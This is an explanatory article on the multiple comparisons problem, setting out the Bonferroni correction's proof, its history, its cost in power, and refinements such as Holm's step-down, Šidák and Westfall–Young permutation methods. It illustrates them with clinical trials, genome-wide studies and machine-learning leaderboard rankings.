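# The Bonferroni correction for many fixed tests, and when adaptive methods improve on it

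## What goes wrong when many hypotheses are tested on the same data?

A statistical test is a rule for deciding whether a pattern in a sample is strong enough to count as evidence about the population behind it. Samples vary by chance, so any such rule is sometimes wrong. An analyst who runs one test can limit the risk of a false alarm to a small, known level. Each further test on the same data carries that risk too, so the chance of at least one false alarm climbs quickly. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem, or multiplicity. It affects clinical trials that measure several outcomes and public rankings of machine-learning models. The best-known remedy, the Bonferroni correction, makes each test stricter in proportion to the number of tests. Whether that is enough depends on how the analyst chose the tests.

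### A single test

A test starts from a null hypothesis, usually the claim that there is no effect, such as that a drug does nothing or a coin is fair. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation are true. Suppose a coin lands heads 61 times in 100 tosses. A fair coin gives a result at least that far from 50, in either direction, about 3.5% of the time, so the p-value is 0.035.

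The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below a cut-off called the significance level, written α and most often set at 0.05. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the significance level is part of the study's design, fixed before the analyst sees any data, while the p-value is a result. They also warn against the most common misreading of the p-value, which in the coin example would be to take 0.035 as a 3.5% chance that the coin is fair. The calculation assumes that the coin is fair, so it cannot also give the probability that it is.

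Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive, or Type I error. With α at 0.05, a test of a true null produces one 5% of the time. A test's power is the probability that it rejects the null when an effect of some stated size exists. Researchers often plan studies for 80% power, so even a well-run study misses an effect of the planned size one time in five. Lowering α gives fewer false positives but, for the same amount of data, less power.

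A confidence interval presents the same reasoning as a range. The 95% interval for an effect contains every effect size that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. Over many valid uses, intervals built this way contain the true value 95% of the time. The 95% describes the procedure, not any one interval. According to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a high proportion of respondents in empirical studies overstate how certain it is that a particular interval contains the true value.

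### Twenty tests

If an analyst runs 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level and all 20 null hypotheses are true, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. *Multiple significance tests* (1995), a short note in the *British Medical Journal*, works through the arithmetic. Each test has a 0.95 probability of giving the correct, non-significant answer. The probability that two tests both do so is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. For all 20, it is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, which leaves a probability of about 0.64 that at least one test gives a false positive.

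| Independent tests of true nulls at 0.05 | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected number of false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 6 | 26% | 0.3 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |

The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US drug regulator's guidance on trials with several outcome measures, gives lower figures of about 5% for two independent endpoints and about 22% for ten. They are lower because the agency counts only errors in the drug's favour, which occur 2.5% of the time in each test.

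The 64% figure assumes that the tests are independent, which real tests seldom are. Bland (2004) points out in *Multiple significance tests and the Bonferroni correction* that medical researchers usually run their tests on the same subjects, so the calculation does not apply exactly. When results tend to rise and fall together, the chance of at least one false positive is lower. In the extreme case of 20 copies of a single test, it is 5%. The expected number of false positives is still 20 × 0.05 = 1 however the tests are related, because the 20 copies produce either 20 false positives or none.

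A sham trial from 1980 shows how persuasive such an error can be. Lee and colleagues randomly assigned the records of 1,073 past patients with coronary artery disease to two imaginary treatments. Overall survival did not differ between the two groups. They then divided the patients by the number of diseased vessels and by whether the heart's left ventricle contracted normally. Among patients with three diseased vessels and abnormal contraction, survival differed significantly between the treatments. These were the sickest patients, so a reader could easily have supposed that the better treatment helps most where the need is greatest. Bland counts six subgroups, which gives a 26% chance of finding at least one significant difference by chance.

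To control this risk, the analyst has to state which tests count together. This set of tests is called a family, and the family-wise error rate is the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis in it, or P(V ≥ 1), where V is the number of true nulls rejected. In the 20-test example, the rate is 0.64. Only true nulls can produce false positives, so if five of the 20 effects were real, the rate would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.54.

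How strong a result looks can depend on which tests are counted in its family. *Multiple significance tests* describes a trial in which Newnham and colleagues randomly assigned pregnant women to standard care or to repeated Doppler ultrasound. Low birth weights were more common in the ultrasound group, with p-values of 0.006 and 0.02 for two different definitions of "low". Either p-value would usually count as significant on its own, but the paper reported at least 35 tests, and birth weight was not the trial's primary outcome. Independent tests of 35 true null hypotheses would produce at least one p-value of 0.006 or less about 19% of the time.

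A more lenient standard is the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the hypotheses an analyst rejects. It suits exploratory work, where a few false positives are acceptable if most of the findings are real.

### Many models on one test set

The same problem appears when researchers evaluate machine-learning models. Suppose they score k models on one test set of n items. Each score is a sample average, so it has sampling error. The top model ranks first partly because it is good and partly because these items happened to suit it.

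Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 70% and are scored on 500 items. Each score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be near 74%, about four points above that model's true accuracy. Real models tend to fail on the same hard items, which makes this overestimate smaller.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much real leaderboards overstate the top score by repeatedly resampling the tasks and reranking the models. Its main case was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, with 173 entries in a snapshot from February 2026. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the estimated overstatement was 0.9 points, or 1.1 to 1.2 with other ways of resampling. An overstatement of 0.9 points is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score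 during 2025. The benchmark could not separate the 13 entries in the leading group.

They also checked the effect more directly by ranking the models on a random half of the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and rescoring them on the other half. The top model's score on the half used for ranking was too high by an average of 2.4 points. Halving a benchmark exaggerates the effect by a factor of about 1.4, so the figure for full-sized benchmarks would be nearer 1.7 points.

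Ranking models can also involve comparing them in pairs, and k models make k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, starts with four models, which make six pairs. Six independent tests at 0.05 would give a 26% chance of at least one false claim. In simulations with four equally good models, the rate was 19%, which is lower because the pairs share models but still nearly four times the nominal 5%. Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly when tested one at a time, and three still did after a correction for the number of pairs.

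### One promise in two forms

The theory of testing, which is about rejecting hypotheses, is closely related to model evaluation, which is about estimating quantities. The rest of the subject uses both.

A holdout is data set aside to check hypotheses or models that were formed on other data. Machine learning practitioners usually split a dataset at random, train a model on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that this works because the model does not depend on the holdout, so its average score there is a valid estimate of its accuracy on the population.

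Many such measurements are statistical queries. A statistical query is a request for the average, over the whole population, of a function φ that assigns each data point a number between 0 and 1. For example, a classifier's error rate is the average of φ when φ is 1 on the points that the classifier gets wrong and 0 on the others. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) chose this form in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* because it also covers means and correlations, and because analysts can carry out most standard analyses using only such queries.

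Nobody can observe the population average, so the analyst accepts an answer close to it. The tolerance τ is the largest acceptable distance between the answer and the true value. The failure probability β is the largest acceptable chance that at least one answer in the whole set of queries misses by more than τ. With k queries, τ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, all k answers lie within 0.1 of their true values with probability at least 95%.

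This guarantee is similar to control of the family-wise error rate because both limit the probability of making even one mistake across a set of tests or estimates. A mistake means rejecting a true null when testing, or giving an answer more than τ from the truth when estimating.

A guarantee that all estimates are accurate also limits false positives. Suppose an analyst wants to find classifiers that beat coin-flipping, which has an error rate of 0.5. For each classifier, the null hypothesis is that its true error rate is at least 0.5, and the analyst rejects it only when the measured error rate is below 0.4. A false positive then requires a measured error rate more than 0.1 below the true one. If the probability that at least one estimate is off by more than 0.1 is at most β, the family-wise error rate is therefore also at most β.

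The guarantee about estimates is harder to meet than the one about false positives. A false positive can occur only if some null hypothesis is true, but an estimate can miss its target even when every null hypothesis is false.

A guarantee that all k measured scores lie within τ of their true values also covers the top score, however the analyst picked it out. The true score of the model with the highest measured score is at most τ below that measured score. The highest measured score is at least as high as the measured score of the truly best model, and the best model's measured score is at most τ below its true score. Choosing by measured score therefore gives a model whose true score is at most 2τ below the best model's.

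### Fixed and adaptive tests

All of this assumes that the k tests or queries were chosen before anyone looked at the data. Suppose an analyst plans to compare two treatments in 20 groups of patients and writes down all 20 group definitions before opening the data file. These tests are fixed, or non-adaptive, because no result from the data influenced the choice of any of them.

Now suppose the analyst runs 19 comparisons and reads the results. The new treatment looks slightly better among women, and slightly better among patients over 75. Neither difference is significant, so the analyst chooses women over 75 as the twentieth group to test. This last test is adaptive because the choice depends on earlier results from the same data. The report still lists 20 tests and 20 p-values, as before. But a different sample could have led the analyst to choose a different twentieth test, so those 20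 tests don't include every test the analyst might have run.

Fixed testing includes some cases that can look adaptive. Running a written list of tests one at a time, and looking at each result along the way, is still fixed testing as long as the list does not change. Reporting only the best of 20 planned comparisons needs a correction for selection, but it is also fixed testing because the comparisons were chosen beforehand. A hypothesis suggested by other data is fixed too. A model trained on one half of a dataset is fixed with respect to the other half until its developer adjusts it after seeing its score there.

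Standard theory assumes that the tests are fixed in advance. According to Greenland and colleagues, the assumptions behind any p-value include that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. The FDA builds this assumption into its procedure by telling drug companies to specify in advance every endpoint in the main families and every analysis of those endpoints.

Machine-learning developers often use scores on a dataset to decide what to try next on the same data. Dwork and colleagues' paper on holdout reuse gives the example of tuning hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, by trying values and watching the holdout score. Developers of language-model systems now search over prompts in a similar way. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions: which candidate scored best on the items at hand, and how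 well a system tuned by the same procedure would do on new ones. The two questions have the same answer for a system fixed before anyone saw a benchmark item. Once the items have guided the search, the winning score may not estimate performance on new data. The 0.9 points that Xu and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified do not include this effect, because their method treats the 173 entries as a fixed pool and leaves out any bias from developers who adapted their submissions to earlier scores.

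## What does the Bonferroni correction guarantee, and why?

The Bonferroni correction keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive, at or below a chosen level α, usually 0.05. An analyst testing k hypotheses rejects those with p-values of α/k or less. With 20 tests and α = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.05/20 = 0.0025. If the tests are independent and all 20 nulls are true, the correction lowers the family-wise error rate from 64% to just under 5%.

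The Doppler ultrasound trial included at least 35 tests, so the Bonferroni cut-off would be at most 0.05/35, or about 0.0014. The p-values for low birth weight, 0.006 and 0.02, are both well above that.

### The proof

The proof combines two facts, the first of which concerns a single test. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) calls a p-value valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that it is at or below c is at most c, for every c between 0 and 1. When the null is true, a valid p-value is therefore 0.0025 or less at most 0.25% of the time.

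The second fact is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For two events, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), because the plain sum counts the overlap twice. Since P(A and B) is never negative, P(A or B) is at most P(A) + P(B). Adding events one at a time extends the bound to any number of them.

Suppose k₀ of the k null hypotheses are true. The analyst does not know how many or which ones are true, but both are facts about the population, fixed before anyone collects data.

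1. A false positive occurs when at least one true null has a p-value of α/k or less. The family-wise error rate is the probability of that event.
2. By the union bound, this probability is at most the sum, over the k₀ true nulls, of the probability that each one's p-value is α/k or less.
3. Each of those p-values is valid, so each term in the sum is at most α/k. This is the step that requires fixed tests.
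4. The sum has k₀ terms, so it is at most k₀·α/k. Since k₀ is at most k, the result is at most α.

If five of the 20 effects are real, k₀ is 15 and the limit is 15 × 0.0025 = 0.0375. If all 20 are real, a false positive is impossible.

Step 3 requires fixed tests because validity describes how one particular test behaves across all the samples the population might produce. The analyst who chose women over 75 as the twentieth group did so because earlier results pointed that way, so the same sample suggested the test and supplied its p-value. Among the samples that would lead the analyst to this group, p-values of 0.0025 or less may occur much more than 0.25% of the time. The union bound in step 2 still holds, since it applies to any events, but the analyst can no longer bound each term by α/k.

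Knowing something about k₀ can make the correction unnecessary. Hemerik's example is an equivalence trial, which aims to show that two treatments differ by less than some margin. The analyst tests two null hypotheses: that the new treatment is better by at least the margin, and that it is worse by at least the margin. They cannot both be true, so k₀ is at most 1, and the analyst can test each at the full level α while keeping the family-wise error rate at α.

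### Any dependence, any mix of true and false nulls

None of the four steps depends on how the p-values are related. The same limit therefore applies when tests share patients, as in subgroup analyses, or share models, as in pairwise comparisons on a leaderboard, provided that each p-value is valid on its own.

The proof also works no matter which nulls are true, a property statisticians call strong control of the family-wise error rate. Weak control limits the rate only when every null is true. Suppose an analyst first tests, at the 0.05 level, whether there is any effect among 20 hypotheses and, if the result is significant, tests each hypothesis at 0.05. If all 20 nulls are true, the first test is significant only 5% of the time, so the procedure has weak control. Now suppose that one effect is very large and the other 19 nulls are true. The first test is then almost certain to be significant,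 and the analyst goes on to test the 19 true nulls at the uncorrected level. If those tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%, whereas the Bonferroni correction would keep it below 5%.

Even strong control does not make a given rejection 95% likely to be correct. Hemerik points out that if every null is true, any rejection is a mistake. The 5% is the share of analyses with a false positive among all such analyses, including the many that reject nothing.

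The correction also limits the expected number of false positives. This number equals the sum in step 2, so it is at most k₀·α/k, as *Control of the mean number of false discoveries* (2007) shows. For 20 tests of true nulls at α = 0.05, the correction lowers it from 1 to 0.05. An analyst willing to accept an average of half a false positive across 1,000 tests could therefore use a cut-off of 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005, ten times the usual Bonferroni cut-off.

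### Unequal shares and adjusted p-values

The analyst can divide α unequally by giving each test i its own level αᵢ, as long as the levels add up to at most α. Each term in step 3 is then at most αᵢ, so the sum is still at most α. With α = 0.05, a trial could test its main outcome at 0.04 and a secondary one at 0.01. Gui, Tosteson and Borsuk (2012), in *Weighted multiple testing procedures for genomic studies*, review methods that weight tests in this way to gain power. The analyst has to set the levels before seeing the data, for the same reason that the tests must be fixed.

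Unequal shares also help when nobody knows how many tests there will be. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) describes a version that tests the j-th hypothesis at level α/2ʲ. The levels α/2, α/4, α/8 and so on never add up to more than α, however many tests follow. But they shrink so fast that the method misses many real effects. With α = 0.05, the tenth test has a level of about 0.00005, a hundredth of what it would get if ten tests shared α equally. Step 3 also still applies, so earlier results must not influence what the tenth test is.

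Instead of lowering the cut-off, the analyst can multiply each p-value by k, capping the result at 1, and reject when this Bonferroni-adjusted p-value is at most α. The decisions are the same, but a reader can compare an adjusted p-value with any α. In the ultrasound trial, where k is 35, p-values of 0.006 and 0.02 become 0.21 and 0.70. With unequal shares, the analyst divides each p-value by its test's fraction of α. If an outcome is given 0.04 of a total α of 0.05, its fraction is 0.8, and a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.03/0.8 = 0.0375.

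Hemerik notes that an ordinary two-sided test can be seen as a Bonferroni correction for two tests. For the coin that landed heads 61 times in 100, the p-value for a bias towards heads is 0.0176. The analyst would have been just as interested in a bias towards tails, so they double the p-value to 0.035.

### How close the limit is to the true rate

The actual error rate depends on how much the false positives overlap. Suppose all 20 nulls are true, and each test rejects when a random draw from the numbers 1 to 400 equals its target number. Each test then has a 1/400, or 0.0025, chance of a false positive.

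| How the 20 tests are related | Chance of at least one false positive | Expected number of false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint errors: one shared draw, 20 different targets | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Independent tests: a separate draw for each | 0.0488 | 0.05 |
| Identical tests: one shared draw, one shared target | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

When no two tests can be wrong together, their error probabilities add up without overlap, so the union bound is exact and the family-wise error rate is exactly α. Any higher cut-off shared by all the tests would therefore break the guarantee for some form of dependence, so an analyst who uses one has to know something about how the tests are related.

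For 20 independent tests, each at the 0.0025 level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.9975²⁰ = 0.0488, just below the 0.05 limit. Šidák's procedure, which is for independent tests, raises this rate to 0.05 by using a slightly higher threshold for each test. If the 20 tests are identical, the rate is only 0.0025, one-twentieth of the limit. Positively correlated tests usually fall between these two cases.

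### The same guarantee for estimates

The union bound also applies to confidence intervals. If an analyst computes k intervals, each at level 1 − α/k, the chance that at least one does not contain its true value is at most k·α/k = α.

For statistical queries, the analyst wants every answer to lie within τ of the population average, except with probability β. This requires a limit on the chance that one answer misses. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, provides one. If a fixed function φ takes values between 0 and 1, and the n data points are independent draws from the population, then

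P(the sample average of φ misses the population average by more than τ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nτ²).

We first bound the chance that the sample average of φ exceeds its population average μ by at least τ. Let D be the sum of φ − μ over the n data points. The sample average is too high by at least τ when D ≥ nτ, which is equivalent to exp(λD) ≥ exp(λnτ) for any positive λ. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches a or more with probability at most m/a, so the chance is at most the mean of exp(λD) divided by exp(λnτ). Because the data points are independent, that mean is a product of n factors, and because φ lies between 0 and 1, each factor is at most exp(λ²/8). The chance is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − nλτ), which is smallest at λ = 4τ, where it equals exp(−2nτ²). The same argument bounds the chance that the average is too low by at least τ, and adding the two bounds gives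 the factor of 2.

For k queries, the union bound multiplies this limit by k. The chance that any answer misses is at most 2k·exp(−2nτ²). Setting this to at most β and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2k/β)/(2τ²).

With τ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the formula becomes n ≥ 50·ln(40k).

| Queries, k | Data points that suffice, n |
|---|---|
| 1 | 185 |
| 10 | 300 |
| 100 | 415 |
| 1,000 | 530 |
| 1,000,000 | 876 |

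A million queries need less than five times as much data as one because the chance of a miss falls exponentially as the sample grows. At this tolerance, each extra data point cuts Hoeffding's limit by about 2%, and about 115 extra points cut it to a tenth. With ten times as many queries, each may fail only a tenth as often, which requires about 115 more points. Going from 1,000 queries to a million takes three such steps, or 346 points.

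Greater precision is much more expensive. Halving the tolerance to 0.05 quadruples the requirement, so 1,000 queries would need 2,120 data points.

All k queries can use the same n data points, and their errors may be correlated in any way. The data points must be independent, and each φ must be fixed in advance. If the analyst builds φ from the same sample, the n values of φ are no longer independent draws with mean μ. Hoeffding's inequality then no longer limits the probability of a single miss, so the proof for estimates fails at the same step as the proof for tests.

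These sample sizes are sufficient but can be larger than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any function with values between 0 and 1. For a single query, the formula gives 185 data points, while the usual normal approximation gives about 97 even in the worst case.

The formula can also give the tolerance for a given dataset. SWE-bench Verified has 173 entries and 500 tasks. If the entries are treated as fixed and the tasks as a random sample of similar ones, then with 95% probability every score is within 9.4 percentage points of its true value. Xu and colleagues estimated that the leaders' scores were overstated by only 0.9 points, but that is an average for one particular set of entries. The 9.4-point tolerance would hold for any 173 fixed entries, however their errors were related.

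### From Boole to Dunn

George Boole's 1854 book on logic and probability states that the probability that m events all happen is at least the sum of their probabilities minus (m − 1), which is equivalent to the union bound. If 20 tests each avoid a false positive with probability 0.9975, the probability that they all do is at least 19.95 − 19 = 0.95. Boole credited the version for two classes to Augustus De Morgan, who gave the example that if most men in a company have coats and most have waistcoats, some must have both.

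Heath and Seneta write in *Boole, George* that the inequality had been forgotten by the time the Italian mathematician Francesco Paolo Cantelli used it in 1917. He needed a tool that worked for dependent events to prove a general form of the strong law of large numbers, the theorem that sample averages converge to the population average.

Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, a professor of financial mathematics in Florence, extended Boole's result in the 1930s. According to the University of St Andrews' *Carlo Emilio Bonferroni*, he wrote a 1935 paper on life assurance for groups of people without assuming that their deaths were independent. A more abstract paper followed in 1936. Bonferroni's inequalities use S₁, the sum of the events' probabilities, and S₂, the sum over all pairs of the probability that both events happen. The chance of at least one event is at most S₁ and at least S₁ − S₂, and further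 terms give alternating upper and lower limits. For the 20 independent tests, S₁ is 0.05 and S₂ is about 0.0012, so the error rate is between 0.0488 and 0.05.

The correction uses only the first of these inequalities, which Bonferroni attributed to Boole. Dewey and Seneta, in *Bonferroni, Carlo Emilio*, suggest that a 1928 talk by Cantelli may have prompted Bonferroni's work. They also suggest that most English-speaking readers probably met the inequalities in William Feller's 1950 probability textbook. Heath and Seneta consider the name "Bonferroni adjustment" a mistake, which they attribute to the name's more musical sound.

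The statistician Olive Jean Dunn turned the inequality into a practical way to construct confidence intervals. She had thought of it early in her doctoral research but assumed that anything so simple would be useless. She spent a long time trying to prove that the slightly shorter intervals for independent variables were also valid for dependent ones, before noticing that the simple intervals were nearly as short. Dunn (1961) published tables for the method in *Multiple Comparisons Among Means* and remarked that others must have used it before. She calculated that 100 intervals with a guaranteed joint coverage of at least 95% have a true coverage of 95.12% in large samples if the estimates are uncorrelated, and about 99.9% if they all coincide.

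Dunn stated that researchers must plan the comparisons in advance. But they could list every comparison that might interest them, even if the list was very large, then look at the data and compute only some of the intervals. This is valid because k counts every interval on the list, including those they don't compute. The same idea can cover some adaptive analyses, if the list includes every transcript (the full record of questions and answers) that could arise.

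Dunn compared her intervals with an earlier method by Henry Scheffé, which covers every possible contrast among a set of means at once. A contrast is a weighted sum of the means whose weights add up to zero, such as the difference between two of them. Scheffé's method therefore lets researchers choose which contrasts to examine after seeing the data. For 50 planned contrasts among ten means in large samples, Dunn's intervals are 0.8 times as long as Scheffé's, so they need about 64% as many observations for the same precision. With more than about 1,260 planned contrasts, Scheffé's intervals are shorter.

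## What does the correction cost, and can a fixed list be tested with less loss?

The Bonferroni correction makes real effects harder to detect because each test has to meet a stricter cut-off. The analyst can accept the lower power, settle for detecting only larger effects, or collect more data. The extra data needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of tests, so each added test requires a smaller increase than the one before.

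### Power and sample size

Suppose each test uses n data points to check whether the true average, δ, differs from zero, and let σ be the standard deviation of the data points. The test statistic is the sample average divided by its standard error, σ/√n, so it varies around δ√n/σ with a standard deviation of 1. A two-sided test with the Bonferroni correction rejects when the statistic is more than z away from zero, where a standard normal variable exceeds z with probability α/(2k).

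A normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20% of the time. For 80% power, the statistic's mean therefore has to be 0.84 above the cut-off, so δ√n/σ = z + 0.84, which gives

n = (σ/δ)²·(z + 0.84)².

With α = 0.05, z is 1.96 for one test, 4.06 for 1,000 tests and 5.45 for a million. To detect an average of 0.2 standard deviations, the analyst needs about 196 data points for one test, 600 for 1,000 tests and 990 for a million.

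In *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests*, Lazzeroni and Ray (2010) also calculated what happens if the sample stays at the size that gives a single test 80% power. The last two columns show the results.

| Tests, k | (z + 0.84)² | Data needed, relative to one test | Power with no extra data | Smallest effect with 80% power and no extra data, relative to one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.85 | 1 | 80% | 1 |
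| 10 | 13.3 | 1.7 | 50% | 1.30 |
| 100 | 18.7 | 2.4 | 25% | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 24.0 | 3.1 | 10% | 1.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 39.6 | 5.0 | 0.4% | 2.25 |

If the sample cannot grow, the correction causes a severe loss of power. Suppose that 1,000 of a million hypotheses describe real effects, and that a single uncorrected test would detect each one 80% of the time. With the correction, the analyst can expect to find about four of them.

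Keeping the same power as the number of tests k grows takes surprisingly little extra data. As with statistical queries, each tenfold increase in k adds a roughly fixed amount to the required sample size, here a little over 5 in (z + 0.84)². Going from one test to ten takes 70% more data, while going from one million to ten million takes only 13% more. Witte, Elston and Cardon (2000), in *On the Relative Sample Size Required for Multiple Comparisons*, found the same near-linear relationship with log k for comparisons of means and of proportions. They caution that the normal approximation becomes less accurate at the extreme cut-offs that a large k requires.

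The logarithm also limits how much shortening the list can reduce the required sample size. The blog Not Stats Chat (2015) makes this point about genetic studies that test only the mutations most likely to matter. By the formula above, cutting a million tests to 1,000 reduces the required sample by only about 40%.

These figures are for the power to detect one particular effect. MDRC's *Statistical Power in Evaluations That Investigate Effects on Multiple Outcomes* points out that studies with several outcomes can define power in other ways. If ten independent tests all concern real effects and each has 50% power after the correction, the chance of finding at least one is 99.9%. That is enough for a study that needs only some sign of benefit, but a study that needs to know about a specific outcome still has only a 50% chance of detecting that effect.

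### The genome-wide threshold

Genome-wide association studies test hundreds of thousands or millions of genetic variants for a link with a disease or trait. The usual cut-off is 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million. *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* (Dudbridge and Gusnanto, 2008) traces it to a proposal that assumed 100,000 genes, five variants in each and a one-sided test for each of a variant's two forms. The human genome turned out to have far fewer genes, but geneticists kept the threshold and now usually justify it as a correction for about a million independent common variants.

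The genome-wide threshold requires five times as many people as a single test at 0.05, but the tiny size of most genetic effects increases the required sample even more. A variant that explains 0.1% of the variation in a trait requires about 39,600 people (39.6/0.001) at the genome-wide threshold and 7,850 at 0.05. If it explains 0.01%, both numbers are ten times as large. Studies of height, obesity and schizophrenia have used more than 100,000 people, according to *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*.

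Even stricter thresholds are now common. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* applies 1 × 10⁻⁸ to a general catalogue of associations and 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ to a study of many proteins. The second threshold is about 3,000 times stricter than the usual one but requires only about 45% more data to detect an effect of the same size.

### Holm's step-down method

In 1979 Sture Holm published a method that rejects everything the Bonferroni correction rejects, and sometimes more, without any extra assumption. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/k, the next with α/(k − 1), then α/(k − 2), and so on. The analyst stops at the first p-value above its cut-off and rejects only the hypotheses before it.

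An exercise in Hemerik's text has five p-values, with α = 0.05:

| Sorted p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Both reject |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | Only Holm rejects |
| 0.025 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | Neither rejects; Holm stops |
| 0.045 | 0.01 | – | Neither rejects |
| 0.245 | 0.01 | – | Neither rejects |

The proof uses the union bound again. If k₀ of the null hypotheses are true, the chance that any of their p-values is α/k₀ or less is at most k₀·α/k₀ = α. Otherwise, every true null has a p-value above α/k₀. When Holm's method reaches the first true null, it has rejected at most k − k₀ hypotheses, all of them false. At least k₀ hypotheses therefore remain, so the cut-off is at most α/k₀. The true null's p-value is above that, so the method stops without a false positive.

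Holm's cut-offs depend on the results, but the tests are still fixed. The proof needs a valid p-value for each hypothesis on the original list, and the stopping rule does not change any of those hypotheses.

Holm's method improves most on the Bonferroni correction when the list is short or many of the effects are large. With two hypotheses, rejecting the first doubles the cut-off for the second, from 0.025 to 0.05. In a genome study, rejecting 100 of a million hypotheses raises the cut-off by 0.01%. In Hemerik's analysis of house prices in Ames, Iowa, the Bonferroni correction rejects 36 of 279 hypotheses, which raises Holm's cut-off from 0.000179 to 0.000206. The smallest remaining p-value is 0.000243, so Holm's method rejects no further hypotheses.

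Holm can add to a set of discoveries but can never produce the first one, because its first cut-off is the same as Bonferroni's. This makes one recent result hard to interpret. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) reanalysed 1,840 comparisons from 1,296 experiments at Spotify. The rule was to launch a product change if at least one "success" metric improved significantly and every "guardrail" metric, which checks for harm, passed its own test. When only the success metrics were corrected, Bonferroni led to a launch in 23.1% of comparisons and Holm in 27.7%. Under that rule, the methods can disagree only when the success metric with the smallest p-value got worse while another improved. The difference amounts to more than 80 comparisons, and it seems unlikely that this happened in so many, so the result is weak evidence of what Holm usually gains.

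Holm's method also gives less informative confidence intervals than Bonferroni, which puts numerical limits on every effect. When Holm rejects a hypothesis, the matching interval may show only that the effect is not zero. According to Schultzberg, this is why Spotify's platform supports only Bonferroni.

Holm's proof allows any dependence between the tests, so the method suits machine-learning evaluations in which every system answers the same questions. *Faster Block-Diffusion Serving with Distribution-Free Risk Guarantees* (2026) uses Holm's method to find settings that keep a text-generation system's failure rate below a chosen limit. All the settings run on the same prompts, so their results are strongly correlated.

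### Using the dependence between tests

An analyst who knows or can estimate how the tests are related may be able to use a higher cut-off than Bonferroni's.

For independent tests, Šidák's procedure runs each test at the level 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k). With α = 0.05 and 20 tests, this level is 0.00256, compared with 0.0025 for Bonferroni. At this α, Šidák's level is never more than 2.6% above Bonferroni's, which reduces the data needed by less than 0.5%.

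This small gain depends on how the tests are related. When no two tests can be wrong together, 20 tests at 0.00256 have a family-wise error rate of 5.12%, just over the 5% limit. Negative dependence of this kind is the main danger. For two-sided tests whose statistics are jointly normal, however, Šidák proved in 1967 that this level keeps the error rate within the limit under any correlation, which settled the question Dunn had struggled with in her doctoral research.

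The Bonferroni correction can be improved much more when the tests have a strong positive correlation. In Schultzberg's simulation of eight metrics with a correlation of 0.95 and no real effects, its family-wise error rate was about 1.2%, a quarter of what it allows. *Some Asymptotic Results on Multiple Testing under Weak Dependence* (2026) cites proofs that this error rate tends to zero as the number of tests grows, for normal test statistics whose correlations all stay above some positive number.

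Peter Westfall and Stanley Young developed a way to use this slack without a formula for the correlation. Hemerik illustrates a version with five car models, testing whether fuel economy is related to each of ten other features:

1. Calculate the strength of the correlation between fuel economy and each feature.
2. Reassign the five fuel-economy figures to the cars in each of the 120 possible orders. This breaks any link with fuel economy but leaves the relationships among the ten features intact.
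3. For each order, recalculate all ten correlations and record the largest.
4. Use the 90th percentile of these 120 maxima as the cut-off, for a family-wise error rate of 10%.

Two features exceed the cut-off of 0.931, with correlations of 0.953 and 0.941. As in Holm's method, the analyst can then remove those two and repeat the calculation. The new cut-off is 0.929, and no other feature exceeds it.

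When features rise and fall together, the largest of the ten correlations tends to be smaller than it would be for ten unrelated features, so the cut-off is lower. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) proves that, for tests that form independent blocks, the Westfall–Young cut-off approaches the best possible single cut-off as the number of tests grows, provided that real effects are rare and the blocks are small compared with their number. If the tests within each block are perfectly dependent, this best cut-off for p-values is close to α divided by the number of blocks. For 1,000 tests in 100 such blocks, it would require about 22% less data than Bonferroni.

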